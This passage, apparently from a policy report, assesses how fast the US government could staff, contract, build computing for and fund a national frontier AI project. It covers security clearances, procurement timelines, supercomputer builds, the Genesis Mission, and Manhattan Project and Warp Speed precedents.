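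Agencies say they corrected the counting method starting in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, so part of the apparent slowdown that winter may be due to the change. The correction is less likely to explain the later improvement, from 220 days in mid-2025 to 148 in early 2026, because both figures came after it. The council's target is 75 days, about half the latest figure.

### Who cannot get a clearance

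The director of the Pentagon's hearings office told the industry committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. But that figure leaves out people no employer could sponsor and people who decided not to apply.

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. However, Executive Order 12968, which sets the general rules, lets an agency give foreign employees with special expertise limited access for a specific project if it can investigate the previous ten years of their lives. They may see nothing more sensitive than the government could release to their home country. Contractors' foreign staff can receive access only up to the Secret level. A British researcher might qualify for part of a project, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly would not.

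Drug use excludes some citizens too. Federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses controlled substances unlawfully. Past use does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but adjudicators consider how recent and frequent it was and whether it is likely to happen again. Recreational cannabis use, though legal in California, can still count against an applicant because federal rules govern clearances. The Institute for Law & AI expects these standards to disqualify or deter useful people, especially in Silicon Valley, though nobody knows how many frontier researchers they would exclude. The institute recommends that agencies review a shorter period of past drug use or grant more waivers to experts who pose little risk.

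The share of foreign nationals is also uncertain. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. They also cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. Neither figure measures citizenship, because some foreign-born researchers have naturalised and some who trained abroad were already American. If, for illustration, 70% of a laboratory's researchers were foreign-born and half of those had naturalised, a citizens-only rule would exclude 35% of its researchers. No good public figure exists for how many have naturalised, but even if the rule excluded a much smaller share, the laboratory would lose people it could not easily replace.

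### The June 2026 export directive

The government briefly drew such a line in June 2026, in the directive that prompted Cowen's remark about nationalisation. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. By 1 July, when they published their article, the department had reversed its ban on Fable 5.

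The episode shows that officials can impose a nationality rule on a frontier company overnight, and that a rule written without regard to how the company works can shut out Americans too. It is weak evidence about a citizens-only project, because the difficulty was in telling which customers were citizens, and an employer can find that out about its staff. The ban was also too short to show whether a laboratory could keep up without its foreign researchers.

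Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals denies most of the laboratories' engineers access to their own models. That claim goes further than their evidence, which covers birthplace rather than citizenship. But a classified project would be stricter than export controls in one respect, because export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens and clearance rules do not.

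### Ways to shorten the wait

Some staff could start work without waiting eight months, because agencies can make a preliminary determination after a few quick checks while the full investigation continues. In April–June 2026, these determinations took 24 days on average for Top Secret-level posts. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Workers who start early cannot necessarily see classified material, and a contractor's employee would need an interim clearance to do so. DCSA does not publish how often it grants interim clearances or how long they take. Interim access would save months, but it would give partly checked people the secrets that a project like Aschenbrenner's is meant to protect from foreign spies.

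Priority processing would compromise secrecy less, because officials could do the same checks sooner. A few hundred urgent cases would barely delay the rest of the queue. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a fast track for AI specialists, with more investigators and reviews that run at the same time. An Air Force pilot program suggests that determined officials can remove much of the administrative delay. It cut the time needed to admit contractors to compartmented information by 60 to 80%, according to a Defense Department official quoted in ISOO's minutes. However, priority processing would not make a complicated foreign history simple to investigate or make a non-citizen eligible.

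A project could also begin with people who already have clearances. DCSA's continuous vetting covers roughly 984,000 contractor staff, and moving an existing clearance within the Defense Department takes about two days. This would be the fastest way to staff the project without weakening the checks. But few of those people are likely to have trained a frontier model, so the project would start with cleared engineers while many of its best researchers waited for clearances. Companies that already do classified AI work would have a head start, though their cleared staff are probably the people who adapt models for military customers and don't include everyone who develops them.

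The remaining option is to leave most of the research unclassified and clear only the people who work on military uses or handle intelligence. Foreign researchers could then stay, and most of the staff could keep working without a pause. The project could still count as government-led under the IAPS definition. But training methods, and perhaps the weights themselves, would remain with people whom only their employer had vetted. That might be acceptable if the government mainly wanted control over a model or a copy of it, but it would defeat a project meant to keep the research from China.

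## Can the government buy computing and sign contracts quickly?

Researchers with security clearances would still need chips and power, and any private employer would need a contract. Federal agencies have four main ways to buy, and each is slow at a different stage.

### How agencies buy

In a competition under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials first research the market, write down what they need and secure the money. They then publish a request for proposals, judge the bids on technical merit and price, negotiate, and sign. Planning can start well before the request is published. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave companies until January 2026 to answer questions about developing AI on classified systems. Answering commits neither side to a contract.

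Losing bidders can challenge the award. In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI, a single very large cloud computing contract, and in October 2019 it chose Microsoft. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies only in December 2022.

Agencies can avoid open competition, and often do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026), 35% of the $793 billion that agencies committed to contracts in fiscal 2025 was awarded without full and open competition. The law allows seven exceptions, but few suit a frontier AI project. One covers work that only one company can do, which an agency could hardly claim while several laboratories compete for the lead. A contract awarded under the urgency exception normally may not run longer than a year. The national security exception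 applies only when publishing the government's needs would do harm, so work does not qualify just because it is classified. The broadest exception lets an agency head choose a company in the public interest after giving Congress 30 days' notice, though the companies left out can still protest.

Other transaction agreements avoid the competition law. But they have no standard clauses, so the two sides have to negotiate terms such as who owns the results, which can take time when the result is a valuable model. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, aims to sign such agreements within 60 to 90 days.

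The Energy Department can add work and money to its existing contract for a contractor-run national laboratory without a new competition. The laboratory's operator buys from suppliers under purchasing rules the department has approved. For a very large computer, however, the operator usually runs its own competition, and the department reviews the project at set stages.

Under the Defense Production Act, an official can put a priority rating on an order. The supplier must then generally accept the order, fill it ahead of unrated ones and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A rating could move a government project to the front of the queue for turbines or servers, but it could not increase a factory's capacity. Officials would still have to write the order and agree on a price.

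The Defense Production Act is weaker than some plans for a national AI project assume. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers need periodic renewal, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). By mid-September the expiry date had moved to December, according to Phillips's *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026). Phillips also reported experts' warnings that nobody has tested such laws on frontier models. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the act by five years.

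### How long awards take

The best official figures on contracting time are in GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024). They cover only the Defense Department, end with fiscal 2022, and measure the days from the request for proposals to the contract's signing, which excludes all the planning before the request.

| Type of award | Fiscal years | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| All awards above $250,000 | 2022 | 32 |
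| Research and development awards above $250,000 | 2019–22 | 137 |
| Awards of $50 million or more | 2019 | 185 |
| Awards of $50 million or more | 2022 | 255 |
| Orders of $250 million or more under an existing contract | 2019–22 | 129 |
| New stand-alone contracts of $250 million or more | 2019–22 | 322 |

Small purchases became faster over these years and large ones became slower. A frontier project would be at the slow end because it would be a very large research effort. The 322-day figure is GAO's median for all high-value stand-alone contracts, competed or not, although the Congressional Research Service cites it as an average for high-value competitions.

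For the largest purchases, placing an order under an existing contract saves more than six months, while skipping competition saves much less. In fiscal 2022, stand-alone contracts of $50 million or more took 262 days with competition and 207 without, and in fiscal 2021 those without competition took longer. Even when there is only one possible supplier, officials have to evaluate the proposal, establish that the price is reasonable and negotiate. The government might therefore take half a year to sign a contract even if it had already chosen an AI company.

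### What the recent reforms changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to remove most requirements not required by statute. Agencies began applying the new text through "model deviations", which let them depart from the old regulation before a formal rule replaces it. Faegre Drinker's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026) adds that Congress's defence policy law for fiscal 2026 and a new Pentagon strategy favour buying commercial products.

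The preference for commercial products could speed up purchases of computing. GAO found that fixed-price contracts, which agencies often use for commercial goods, took a median of 77 days, compared with 209 for contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs. The government could rent a data centre as a commercial purchase at a fixed price. Developing a new frontier model is harder to price in advance, so a company might insist that the government reimburse its costs, which the regulation forbids for commercial purchases.

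The rewrite leaves the competition law and the right to protest in place because only Congress can change them. GAO's figures predate the reforms, so they cannot show whether awards have become faster. Agencies do not always start from scratch when they buy AI. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) describes some agencies that awarded new contracts and others that adopted capabilities vendors brought to them.

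### Building a supercomputer

Frontier, a conventional Energy Department supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, took five years to go from a request for proposals to full service. The request came out in April 2018, and the department announced a contract with the manufacturer Cray in May 2019. The first cabinets arrived in autumn 2021, the machine topped the world rankings in May 2022, and full service for users began in April 2023. Choosing a supplier took 13 of the 60 months. Most of the remaining time was spent developing chips that did not exist when the contract was signed, then installing and debugging the machine.

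The Department of Energy now also works through partnerships in which companies contribute equipment or money. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a slide presentation the department gave in March, lists Lux, Equinox and Solstice as such partnerships, alongside conventional machines. The department and the companies announced all the machines below in October 2025.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main companies | Promised | Progress |
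|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | Early 2026 | Online in under a year |
| Equinox | Argonne | Oracle, Nvidia | First half of 2026 | No opening date in the department's first-year highlights |
| Solstice | Argonne | Oracle, Nvidia | No date given | No opening date in the department's first-year highlights |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | 2027 and 2028 | Test server due in summer 2026 |
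| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Delivery in 2028, use in 2029 | In development |

NNSA (2026) gives the dates for Mission and Vision. Lux entered the world supercomputer rankings in 14th place in November 2026 (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The department does not say exactly when Lux came online, so the system may have met its original date or missed it by several months.

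Lux and Discovery are part of the same $1 billion deal, but their promised dates are about three years apart. Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery depends on a later generation. An agency can therefore have a machine within a year of announcing it if it accepts chips already on the market. If it wants a custom design, it will have to wait for the chips, however quickly it signs the contract.

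The fastest private build is Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) reports that it took just over four months, and that people in the industry usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. xAI saved time by moving into an empty factory and running gas turbines on the site. Colossus opened with 100,000 Nvidia chips, the same number now planned for Solstice, which will use newer ones.

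Private builders also wait for chips and grid connections. A power plant of more than three gigawatts has historically taken about five years, regardless of who wanted the electricity. Government contracting adds time before building starts. If awarding the contract took 322 days and building took 16 months, the project would take about 27 months, plus planning time. Officials could recover some of that time by preparing the site and ordering power equipment while they negotiated.

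### Buying access to existing models

The Pentagon has obtained frontier models much faster than it could have built one. In June 2025 it signed an other transaction agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, committing only about $2 million at signature. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. The companies had already paid to develop the models, so the Pentagon needed only to adapt them to military work.

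These agreements leave the companies in charge of training but leave room for disputes over how the military can use the models. By February 2026, such a dispute had led the Pentagon to give Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) discusses the ultimatum together with the government's power to compel companies. Access agreements are quick partly because they do not settle who controls the technology. A contract for a government-led project would have to settle that before anyone signed.

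### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a federal AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department opened a $293 million call for proposals in March 2026, received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks and announced the first 278 projects in July. By October the total had reached 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Eight months from a presidential order to the first awards is quick for a new federal research programme. But these are research awards, not the large purchases a frontier project would need.

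Most of the awards are probably small. The March call offered $500,000 to $750,000 for nine-month projects and $6 million to $15 million for three-year ones. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes the $5 billion as federal commitments to expand the mission. That sum seems to cover more than these awards, because 278 awards of $15 million each would total only about $4.2 billion. The average of $18 million per project therefore overstates what a typical team receives. Partner companies and institutions have promised a further $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing.

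The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Its teams apply AI to problems such as designing nuclear plants and planning the electricity grid. The Department of Energy (2026) is also developing a model for the mission, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, a small American company whose largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters. The department plans to release the weights publicly for researchers to adapt. It invites laboratories and universities to contribute scientific data, and it asked the first contributors to deliver within two weeks of the application deadline. The mission has no mandate to run a laboratory that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of this work requires one.

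Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. That is nearly 180 times the federal commitments to Genesis. It is also more than all federal agencies committed to contracts in fiscal 2025, although Anthropic will spend the money over several years.

### The size of a national project, and who must fund it

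Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how large an AI project could be if the government spent the same share of national income on it as on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of national income in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo programme was 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

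Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with a fifth set aside for costs other than hardware, and chip performance per dollar that improves by 30% a year. Running that hardware for 100 days at 40% of its capacity would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A separate projection, based on Nvidia's sales, gives the equivalent of 27 million of its H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, and companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

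Most of the gain would come from pooling hardware that companies would have bought anyway, which would by itself bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Berg and Ho assume funding and political support, so their estimate covers what chips and power would allow, not whether agencies could spend the money that fast. They also suggest that the government could requisition electricity under the Defense Production Act, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The private sector has since grown towards the scale they describe, and Anthropic's commitments alone equal almost four years of spending at the Apollo rate.

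A company can commit money it expects to earn or raise later, but federal officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated. A new project would normally need a place in the president's budget, approval from both chambers and a release of funds by the White House budget office before an agency could sign a large contract.

Congress often fails to pass a full budget by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, and passes a stopgap law instead. The current one runs to 11 December 2026 and bars agencies from starting any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). An agency that decided to start a new frontier AI project in October 2026 would have had to wait at least until Congress passed a full budget or made an exception, even if it had a contract ready to sign.

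Officials can sometimes start sooner by using money from existing programmes, but other researchers then lose funding. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office has diverted research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A diversion large enough to pay for a frontier laboratory would meet much stronger resistance.

### The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed

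The government has overcome all these delays before. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942 and within days could use the highest wartime priority rating, AAA, for its supplies. The first atomic bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, less than three years later. A law passed after Pearl Harbor let agencies sign contracts without following the usual purchasing rules, and the Army could take land quickly through the courts. Leaders in Congress hid the project's money in larger military budgets.

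Private organisations did most of the work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The government supplied the money, priorities and overall direction, much as it would in a consortium or a single-contractor project.

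Operation Warp Speed was faster still. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. Congress had already appropriated emergency money, and an existing law shielded the manufacturers from most lawsuits. Officials used other transaction agreements for several of the largest deals and priority ratings to get scarce supplies. The government backed six vaccines, paid for some manufacturing before the trials had finished, and promised to buy doses. Regulators authorised two of the six that year. The companies kept their staff and their products, and Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal development money.

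An AI project could repeat some of what made these projects fast. Congress could again appropriate emergency money quickly, and companies could keep doing the technical work. Other transaction agreements are already available, and the government could again spread its money across several developers instead of trying to pick the winner.

Priority ratings would be less useful. In 1942 the government used them to take materials from other users for a purpose no company was pursuing. Today the main competitors for advanced chips are the AI and cloud companies that the project would depend on, so a rating would mostly move chips from one of them to another unless they had already merged their efforts. Many of these chips are made in Taiwan, where an American priority rating has no legal force. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the events most likely to prompt a national project,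 could also cut off the supply.

The goals differ too. Warp Speed could promise to buy a vaccine that passed a trial because officials could define success in advance. A similar promise for AI would need a test that still mattered when the model was ready, which is hard to write when the field moves so fast. Groves and the managers of Warp Speed were also working towards a product, and the emergency could end once they had it. A frontier laboratory has to order its next cluster while the current model is still in training, so the government would need to keep buying at emergency speed for years, with new money from Congress each time.
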